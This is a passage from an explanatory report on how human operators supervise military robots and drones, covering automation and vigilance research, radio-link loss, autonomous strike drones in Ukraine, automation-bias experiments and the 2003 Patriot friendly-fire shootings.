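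The evidence that automation reduces workload is mixed. Workload fell in six of the 12 experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. Onnasch and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.05 for the average effect, but their test statistic implies about 0.11. One of the two experiments in which workload rose was Endsley's later one with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999), in which awareness also rose.

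Onnasch and colleagues place the critical boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. A robot that marks a possible enemy vehicle and leaves the response to its operator is below this boundary, while one that proposes an attack and waits for approval is above it, even though the operator still makes the final decision. In experiments with automation above the boundary, the score for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall.

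That figure comes from only two experiments, both co-authored by Onnasch and Manzey. The boundary is plausible because it fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation that choosing keeps people mentally involved, but two experiments are weak support for a design rule. The scores describe only how consistent each trend was, not how many seconds or mistakes an extra level of automation would add.

### The dispute over plant operators

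Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in industrial plants, counted only four experiments with anyone else (*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, 2018). Only one of those four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured what happened when the automation failed. It found no relation between the degree of automation and any of the outcomes. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) traces their doubts to a series of plant-simulator studies that began in 1997.

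In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with four degrees of computer support, starting with none. Their situation awareness rose with automation. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

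Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the computer support had never failed. Instead, a valve in the plant failed, and the support was there to help with that. They also criticised the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important a reading was but not what it currently showed. The study did not measure routine performance, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

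The difference between a stuck valve and failed software also matters for robots. A robot that stops for a possible target is working as designed, much like the procedure software when the valve stuck, but if it drives past a target without detecting it, the automation itself has failed. The plant study therefore gives some hope that a trained operator can handle an ordinary request, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the robot misses a target and sends no request.

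Even that hope is limited, because the plant crews were following procedures together in a control room and were already involved in the work when the valve stuck. A gunner who last thought about the robot ten minutes ago is in a worse position. The closest match to the gunner's situation would be an experiment in which experienced soldiers do other work, answer occasional requests, and sometimes have to catch something the robot has missed.

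### Hours with almost nothing to do

*Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) notes that military drone operators often work eight-hour shifts in which little happens. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues) quotes a Predator pilot who said that boredom made up 90 per cent of the job and that the other 10 per cent included having to shoot.

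Researchers disagree about whether laboratory studies of monitoring exaggerate the decline in attention, according to *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019). Peter Hancock blames the displays in typical experiments, which are dull and give people no control, so operators with better equipment might do better. Joel Warm and his colleagues argue that automation turns operators into monitors however good the display is. Warm's group also found the decline in a study of drone operation, so it is hard to dismiss as a product of dull laboratory tasks.

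Mary Cummings's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran longer experiments than most. For *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants spent almost half the time distracted and became less able to keep their attention on the task.

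Yet four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. The second-best scored only 1 per cent below the best and was distracted for almost a third of the session. He periodically switched his attention back to the vehicles, just enough to help when they needed it. Reaction times generally shortened over the four hours, possibly because people were still learning the task.

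People also make work for themselves. Hart, in *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control of networked unmanned vehicles* (2010), found that operators with different amounts of required work tended to be busy for a similar share of the time, well above what the task needed. In the experiment by Mkrtchyan and colleagues, nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. The system required about five minutes of work per session (2.1 per cent of the time), but the students were busy for 35 minutes (14.6 per cent), partly because they kept changing the areas the vehicles were searching.

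Although these nine could use laptops and phones, they were distracted only 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 44 per cent in Hart's study. They may have been unusually good at the job, since most scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom. But their distraction rose to 15 per cent in the second session, and several said they no longer felt they had to watch so much. Operators might well watch even less after many quiet shifts.

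The experiments suggest that an operator doesn't need to watch continuously if a response can wait until the next check. They don't support the same conclusion for a target that is visible for only ten seconds. The students also didn't have to make the switch the Predator pilot described, from hours of boredom to firing a real weapon.

### The time course of one request

To answer a robot's request, an operator has to notice it, recover the context, judge the image, and then return to what they were doing. The times below are invented, but they illustrate how the operator's awareness before the request affects each of these steps.

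| Step | What the operator does | Checked the robot a minute ago | Last looked 40 minutes ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees or hears the request and turns to it | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Recover context | Works out where the robot is, what it was doing and what is near it | 5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Judge | Studies the image and answers | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Return | Finds out what has changed in the earlier task and resumes it | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |

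The first operator answers after 28 seconds and the second after 70, although both study the image for the same length of time. If the robot can safely wait only a minute, the second operator has to spend less time on the judgement or skip some of the context. That operator might correctly recognise a vehicle in the cropped image but not remember that a friendly patrol had gone into that valley half an hour earlier, which the image would not show.

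Average workload would barely show the difference between the two operators. With two requests an hour, the first is busy with the robot for 1.8 per cent of the time and the second for 4.7 per cent. Both are far below the 70 per cent at which operators' performance has dropped in experiments, but the second operator may have no attention to spare during the 85 seconds each request takes.

A workload questionnaire can also hide a short peak in workload. Suppose an operator would rate 58 minutes of an hour at 10 out of 100 and the other two at 95. The average over the hour is about 13, which would suggest an easy job. People may not average their experience exactly this way, but a single score at the end of a mission can't separate the quiet periods from the busy ones. Researchers would learn more by timing each step and asking for a rating soon after each request from the robot.

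That record should also include the operator's return to the earlier task. A gunner who spends 70 seconds answering a robot comes back to a scene that has kept changing, and has to work out what is happening for a second time. The time between the request and the answer doesn't include this recovery.

Operators may also skip catching up on the situation because they don't realise they need to. Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia found that people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*). A soldier's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have kept up with a robot.

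Losing some awareness doesn't always lead to a bad decision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. An operator can answer some requests, such as whether a fallen branch is small enough to drive over, with almost no knowledge of what came before, but deciding whether to attack usually requires much more.

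### Losing the skill to take over

Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an operator usually takes over from a machine because something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual. But the operator is out of practice because the machine has been doing the routine work. For example, a ground robot tends to request manual driving when it is wedged between rocks, so an operator who hasn't steered it for weeks has to start with the hardest driving of the mission.

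Manual and mental skills don't fade equally. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots were somewhat rusty but could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who followed the flight more actively while the automation was running seemed to keep these mental skills better.

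If robot operators are like airline pilots, occasional practice with a joystick would preserve only some of the skills they need. They would also have to practise planning a route, locating the robot from incomplete information and recognising a faulty sensor. Robot operators may be worse off than the pilots, who learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Soldiers who join a unit after its robots can already drive themselves may never have learned these skills.

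### What might keep operators aware

A 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gives some support to periodic manual control, which made people better at catching the automation's failures. The operator has to do the work again during these periods, so a commander would probably schedule them for quiet times, since a handover at the wrong moment could be worse than no handover.

Operators seem to stay more aware of the situation when they control changes in automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 Army aviators on a laboratory task with several jobs to do at once. When software estimated that their workload called for a change, it either switched the automation itself or let the aviator decide. When the aviators decided, they understood the situation better across these changes and were better at judging when to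 rely on the automation.

In the same experiment, displays that showed the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding. Explanations helped in Mercado's experiment and added no workload, but the aviators may have had less time to read them because they were doing several tasks at once. The aviators' task used gauges and simulated controls, so the experiment doesn't show which result applies to a robot that sends an image every half hour.

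The design of the controls can make a handover easier. Ballas and colleagues (1992) studied cockpit tasks that pilots did only intermittently and a computer did the rest of the time. A display that let people act directly on the objects shown made it easier to resume the task. It could also interfere with the other task they were doing by hand, which would be a concern for a gunner.

A brief summary before the decision could reduce the 40 seconds of catching up in the example. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), Mark St. John, Harvey Smallman and Daniel Manes tested two ways of helping people resume monitoring a simulated airspace after an interruption. A fast replay of what they had missed did not help, but a list of the changes did. A robot could likewise send three lines of text with its image, covering how far it had travelled, which other vehicles had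 moved, and what it had seen nearby. The summary would leave out anything the software hadn't detected, so it could also make an operator too confident.

Prompting people to pay attention has been less successful. Mkrtchyan and colleagues played doorbell-like chimes through the students' headphones, at a rate that varied over time, to encourage regular checks. The chimes did not significantly change scores or attention, and some students who were already watching the screen didn't understand why they were hearing them. The most distracted student followed the rhythm of the chimes and scored above average with them, but one person is too few to show that chimes help people who get distracted.

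Practice requests might work better, because they give the operator something to judge. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) that people searching simulated baggage images missed 7 per cent of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. A robot operator could judge 20 recorded images during a quiet spell and find out at once which answers were wrong. The software would have to keep these sessions separate from live requests, so that nobody could approve a real attack thinking it was an exercise.

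Armed forces could also choose people who cope well with quiet work. In the chime experiment, more conscientious students tended to score higher without the chimes, though the link was marginal. But Cummings told MIT News that conscientious people might be good at watching a nuclear reactor but may hesitate to fire a weapon. Shorter shifts would avoid that problem, but Kelley and colleagues found few studies of how long drone operators can go before their performance drops. *Boredom in the Workplace* (2015), a review of research on boredom in automated work, calls for remedies that researchers have yet to develop.

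## What happens when the decision comes too fast or the radio link fails?

When there is no time or radio link for a human decision during an attack, people usually decide in advance what the machine may do. On some warships, the crew switches on a mode in which the ship's weapons fire at incoming missiles unless someone stops them. In Ukraine, an operator may choose a target and let the drone finish the attack alone, or choose only an area and a type of target. People then decide earlier and more broadly, knowing less about what the weapon will hit.

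### Adding up the seconds

A person's answer is useful only if it arrives in time. The table compares two invented cases. In the first, a ship's radar detects a missile 20 seconds away, and the ship's gun must open fire within 12 seconds to stop it. In the second, a scouting robot has found a parked vehicle and can safely stay where it is for ten minutes. The manager of DARPA's RACER programme says human scouts might go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory to do this kind of job.

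| Step | Incoming missile | Parked vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The machine sends its request | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| The operator notices it | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| The operator understands the situation | 6 seconds | 40 seconds |
| The operator decides | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| The answer travels back | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Total | 15 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Time available | 12 seconds | 600 seconds |

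The ship's crew would answer three seconds too late, even though they work much faster than the robot's operator. An instant link would save only two of those seconds, but if the radar picked up the missile ten seconds sooner, the crew could approve the shot with seven seconds to spare. If four missiles arrived together, though, even that crew would have less than six seconds for each.

The robot's operator has more than eight minutes to spare, which is enough to ask for another picture or consult a colleague.

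### Why some defensive weapons offer only a veto

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since 1980, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a similar mode in the Navy's Aegis air-defence system in *Army of None* (2018). The crew sets threat criteria beforehand, and the system fires at whatever meets them unless someone stops it.

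If such a weapon needed approval for each shot, a crew that took too long would lose the ship. A veto mode avoids this, but it doesn't give the crew more time to think. In the illustration, a crew that needed 15 seconds to decide would still be considering the radar track when the gun fired. They could stop it in time only if they already had a reason to, such as knowing that one of their own helicopters was due back.

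The crew therefore makes its main decision when it switches the mode on and sets the criteria. At that point, the crew may have several minutes to check which friendly aircraft are nearby. Few harmless objects fly fast and low towards a warship, but defensive weapons can still hit the wrong target, as when US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

US policy has long treated these weapons separately. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons exempted some supervised systems from an extra review by senior officials. To qualify, a system had to defend crewed ships or bases against attacks that were very fast or came in large numbers, and it couldn't select people as targets. The directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. These categories may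 change, because a White House memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

### Four things a robot can do without a link

An operator who hasn't answered a request may still be studying the picture, and can still call the robot back. If the link has failed, they can do neither and may not learn what the robot has done until much later, so the robot needs a rule it can follow by itself. FAS, an American research organisation, noted that the 2012 directive listed degraded communications among the failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

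| What the robot does | Mission success | Risk | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | The task stops, and a target may leave | The robot may run out of power or become a target | Light during the outage, heavy when the link returns |
| Withdraws | The task usually fails | A wrong attack is unlikely, but the way back may be dangerous | Someone has to plan and launch the mission again |
| Continues on an earlier authorisation | Good if little has changed | The robot may act on outdated information | Much of the work moves to before the mission |
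| Decides alone | The robot can attack targets that nobody had found beforehand | Nobody checks its choice | Lightest during the mission, but people may have to investigate afterwards |

Holding is the cautious choice for a weapon, but it can produce a rush of work. If five ground robots lose their link for ten minutes and each stops with a question, the operator receives no requests during the outage and then five at once. If each takes 70 seconds to answer, the operator reaches the last one 4 minutes 40 seconds after the link returns.

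A robot could sometimes shorten the outage by turning back to the last place where it had a signal and asking from there.

If the link to an uncrewed vehicle failed, the 2012 directive allowed its semi-autonomous weapons to continue against targets or specific groups of targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but not to select new ones. How much choice this left the software depended on how broadly an army defined a group. For example, "the three trucks at this crossroads" leaves far less choice than "trucks in this valley".

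### Ukraine's ground robots still need a driver

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links heavily, so the four options matter every day. Ground robots have the fewest alternatives. They already carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, but most are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to an analysis by two retired US Army leaders that Military Times summarises.

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that people were still steering the machines remotely. The attack kept soldiers away from the fighting, but it did not show that fewer people could run the robots. CSIS also found that Ukrainian companies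 had done little to develop self-driving ground robots, which must handle more difficult surroundings than aircraft.

A robot that drives itself and asks for decisions would depend much less on the radio link than one steered remotely. Suppose the link works 70 per cent of the time during an hour-long mission. A remotely steered robot would stand still for the other 18 minutes. A self-driving robot with four questions would find the link down for about one of them, and if it had to wait three minutes each time that happened, it would lose less than four minutes in all.

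### Drones that finish the attack alone

Ukraine's drones more often continue under an authorisation the operator gave earlier. The operator finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone for the last seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both sides now use this routinely. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes how a Ukrainian drone lost its link in November 2025 and still hit a Russian tank this way.

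Links can also fail without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies lessons from the war for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that steep dives sometimes break the satellite connection of the Hornet, a longer-range attack drone. His interview appears in Dnes.bg's Bulgarian report *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. A drone that paused mid-dive for a human decision would be useless, so the operator has to decide before the dive begins.

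The reported gains are large but hard to check. CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raises strike success rates from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. It also says such strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, although the midpoints of those ranges imply a factor of five. The Fourth Law told Litnarovych of UNITED24 Media that its TFL-1 guidance module made strikes two to four times as effective, while the Hindustan Times gives the company's figure as two to five times. None of these accounts describes a comparison of similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software.

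The software probably makes the operator's job easier, since it takes over the hardest steering. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, which suggests that these drones take less skill to operate. A crew might use the time the software saves to launch more drones.

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence stated in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". It also reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but did not give the underlying figures.

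In the tests the ministry described, drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A company passed if it succeeded in two of three attempts, and six did. A drone with an even chance of hitting on each attempt would pass half the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of reliability. Six passes out of seven are stronger evidence, because a result that good would happen only about 6 per cent of the time if every drone had an even chance. But the ministry mentions no civilian vehicles or friendly troops in the test area, so the tests show that the drones could hit a vehicle but provide little evidence of whether they would avoid hitting the wrong one.

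### Choosing an area instead of a target

For strikes more than 50 kilometres behind the front, the ministry describes a broader kind of decision. An operator flies the drone until it reaches a designated grid square, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). The software then locks on when it recognises the designated kind of equipment or structure. If it is searching for an air-defence position, it identifies the launcher or radar and "automatically designates the target", in the ministry's words (quoted in Konyk, 2026, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*).

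Both of the ministry's statements can be true. A person decides to carry out a strike by sending the drone to a grid square to look for radars, and the software decides which radar to hit. This gives the person much less control than marking a particular radar on a screen, but "a human makes the decision" describes both cases.

The practice may be common. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The source didn't say how often the software, rather than a person, had picked the individual target.

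On 6 July 2026, Russian forces launched about six small drones with no radio link towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by the Hindustan Times, one drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed and struck an apartment building, and three people died. An analyst called this fully autonomous targeting, while McAuliffe calls it partial autonomy because people had picked the general area. They agree on the facts, so readers can learn little from either label without knowing what people chose and what the software chose.

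Russia's V2U drone also appears to decide alone. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found no equipment that would let an operator control them, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

Ukraine may have tried this too. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a drone developer's claim that ten drones cut their links near Chasiv Yar in 2024, then found and killed Russian soldiers without human involvement. Kyiv hasn't confirmed it, and McAuliffe notes reports that the drones were following a pre-programmed plan. She also reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that could select targets without contact with a pilot, though the country wasn't mass-producing it. His account is hard to reconcile with the ministry's general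 assurance unless launching the drone counts as the decision to strike.

Some developers have held back from enabling automatic firing. One told the BBC (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*) that his company could do so but hadn't, because of the danger to friendly troops. He wanted more feedback from soldiers about when it would be safe.

### Small swarms with one operator

Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it also wants each operator to handle more drones. In *One pilot, five bombers*, Mukhina (2026) reports that a unit called Lasar's Group has assigned a whole five-bomber raid to one operator. Two Ukrainian systems divide the work between operator and software differently.

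With Sine Engineering's Pasika, the operator assigns each drone an area on a map, and the drones fly there and circle until the operator tells them to strike, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. The operator can switch between the drones' video feeds to pick targets. Sine's founders say Pasika isn't an autonomous swarm and claim a "three-to-five times increase in operational efficiency" in MEXC's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a repost of a Forbes article. They don't define efficiency, so the figure could refer to drones launched per operator or targets hit. The operator no longer does most of the flying but still has to judge each target separately, and the drones can circle only as long as their batteries last.

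Swarmer's software automates more of the attack after the target is chosen. In one reported mission, an operator used a scouting drone to find a target, and two bombers then attacked it automatically. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) reports that the drones can coordinate the order of attack and adjust if a battery runs low. The operator makes one decision for several aircraft, which saves work, but one mistaken identification can lead to several attacks.

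Swarmer's developers say the operator still decides whether to strike, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. But another of the newsletter's articles on Swarmer says that a person can step in if a single drone goes wrong, whereas with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". If so, the operator approves the attack but has no useful veto afterwards.

Swarmer's founder told Defense One (2025) that soldiers had used the company's software in more than 70,000 operations and that it had cut crews from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. So a mission with "one operator" can still need three people. If those three ran the reported group of one scout and two bombers, there would be one person per drone. Larger groups would improve the ratio, but early missions overloaded the networks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered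 drone swarms against Russian forces*.

*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, is more sceptical. It describes current swarms as one operator with several platforms, and finds that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. This could be consistent with 70,000 operations if most involved only two or three drones, or used the software for something simpler than a coordinated attack.

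### What the person doesn't know in advance

An operator who marks a vehicle just before the final approach loses little information. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, during which a civilian car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 280 metres. A drone that flies 120 kilometres to a grid square at 120 kilometres an hour arrives an hour after launch. In that time, the same car can come from a town 50 kilometres away and park beside the target.

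The person who authorises the longer flight doesn't know which vehicle the software will choose or who will be near it. They also can't know whether the soldiers there will be trying to surrender or whether friendly troops will have reached the area. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly argues that the user of any autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

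An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself might malfunction on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. An enemy can also disguise its vehicles. Russian forces have painted theirs with zebra-like stripes, apparently to confuse the drones' software.

The one real advantage of deciding before launch is that a commander has time to study maps, consult a legal adviser and reject a poor plan. Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) argues that the pre-launch review should include the design of a swarm, because the design determines at which points a human can make a decision. If the software doesn't require someone to confirm each target, a commander can't add that step during the attack.

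An army can keep an advance authorisation narrow by naming only a few targets, drawing a small area and setting an early expiry time. Each limit prevents some mistaken attacks but also some correct ones. If an enemy launcher moves one kilometre outside the permitted area, the drone may not attack it.

Better cameras could supply some of the missing information, such as whether a civilian bus has stopped beside the launcher, but they couldn't show that a commander has called off the attack since the drone lost its link.

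## When is an approval a real decision?

An approval is a real decision only if the operator has time to think, sees information that could change the answer, and is able to refuse. The operator should also refuse bad requests more often than good ones. A rule that a person must approve every shot doesn't guarantee any of this. In 2003 a US air-defence system misidentified a British aircraft as an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to consider the threat, and fired, killing both airmen.

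### Four conditions

| Condition | What the operator needs | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to notice the request, catch up and judge it | Compare actual answering times with the time a careful judgement takes in tests |
| Relevant information | Something that would look different if the request were wrong | Ask what the operator could have seen that would have led to a refusal |
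| Ability to refuse | A refusal that is as easy as an approval and carries no penalty | Compare the steps and consequences of each answer |
| Refusals that depend on quality | Enough skill and attention to tell good requests from bad | Compare refusal rates for requests known to be good and known to be bad |

The time an operator has for each decision depends on how many requests arrive. An operator who stays busy for no more than 70 per cent of an hour has 42 minutes to answer them. That allows 84 seconds per request if there are 30, but only 21 seconds if there are 120, and those 21 seconds must also cover catching up on what the robot has been doing.

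More time doesn't help if the request lacks the information the operator needs. A cropped image may show clearly that an object is a truck but not whose truck it is, and the operator could study it for ten minutes without learning more.

Refusing can also take more work than approving. Suppose an approval takes 5 seconds, but a refusal requires a written explanation and takes a minute. An operator who refuses ten requests in an hour then spends about nine minutes more than one who approves them all. A busy operator would have a good reason to approve doubtful requests.

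The overall refusal rate doesn't show whether an operator is deciding. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are bad. A careful operator refuses 15 of the bad ones and two of the good ones. A careless operator refuses 17 at random, and on average only three or four of those are bad. Both refuse 17 per cent of requests, but the careless operator's answers don't depend on what is being requested.

A low refusal rate may mean that the robot sends few bad requests. A unit could check whether the operator is missing them instead by adding deliberately wrong requests to an exercise. An operator who usually catches three-quarters of these would miss three in a row less than 2 per cent of the time, so even a short test could expose someone who approves everything.

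### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a farmer's truck. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

Relying on a machine can be a sound choice rather than a bias. If software identifies vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time and the operator alone would manage 80 per cent, accepting every identification produces fewer errors. But the operator's approval then makes the identifications no more accurate than the software's own.

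In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people take such advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

They then usually received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers told them it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The suggestion was randomly right or wrong.

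Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. After AI advice, people who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

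These figures include people who correctly accepted good advice, so they are not rates of automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. It is sensible for someone who is almost guessing to follow a well-tested adviser.

Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably helped them resist it. A robot's request usually includes the software's conclusion, so the operator may never form a separate opinion.

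### Cadets at West Point

Military training may reduce automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

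Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, but these appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. Training therefore seems to help, but the cadets still accepted about one wrong suggestion in 12.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. The figure probably results from how they counted. About half of the cadets' 516 trials should have had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. That is implausible for people who identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. The count makes more sense if it includes trials in which cadets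 were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. The cadets' response is encouraging because people should rely more on equipment with a better record. But the description had no bearing on whether a particular suggestion was right, so a cadet who relied on it was judging the adviser's reputation instead of the picture.

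The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so some of the difference may come from the public's greater experience with AI since then. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft before they received any advice. None of them had to answer a radio or supervise other robots, and the test couldn't measure errors of omission. The results are good evidence that future officers don't automatically accept what a machine tells them, but not that a tired operator would do as well on the fortieth request of a shift.

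### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The computer classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for a friendly identification signal and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's transponder had failed. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

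The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had covered general threats but not how to recognise false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little information about what was flying in the wider area. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

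The crew could refuse, and they had more time than participants in the aircraft experiments. But they lacked practice in doubting the computer and information that would have shown it was wrong.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. He did not mean it as an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. His order therefore started an attack that nobody had decided to make.

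The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) concluded that largely automatic operation, with crews who had learned to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks better than the war they were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, about four of its 13 missile alerts, or nearly a third, would have been false.

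An Army general asked John Hawley's team to investigate Patriot operators' lack of vigilance and their "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated the system without thinking enough about the job this left for people. Operators had to monitor a mostly reliable machine for long periods and then intervene within seconds when it went wrong, which people do badly. The Army had trained them mainly in routine drills, when they needed practice in judging doubtful tracks.

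Neither Hawley's analysis nor the British inquiry gives a workload score for the crews. The role of workload is therefore inferred from their job, in which long quiet periods could end in a decision that took all their attention.

Crews can also reject correct information. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the recorded data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported that it was descending. Kahn and colleagues overstate what the ship's Aegis system did when they write that it had identified the aircraft as civilian. Unlike in the Tornado case, where more doubt might have prevented the loss, the crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted the display more.

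### Lavender and the 20-second approval

Lavender is an Israeli computer system that reportedly rates how likely people in Gaza are to belong to armed groups. It is a decision aid rather than an autonomous weapon, since it is not a robot and does not fire anything. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) also draws this distinction. Lavender is still a useful comparison because people reportedly had to approve its suggestions.

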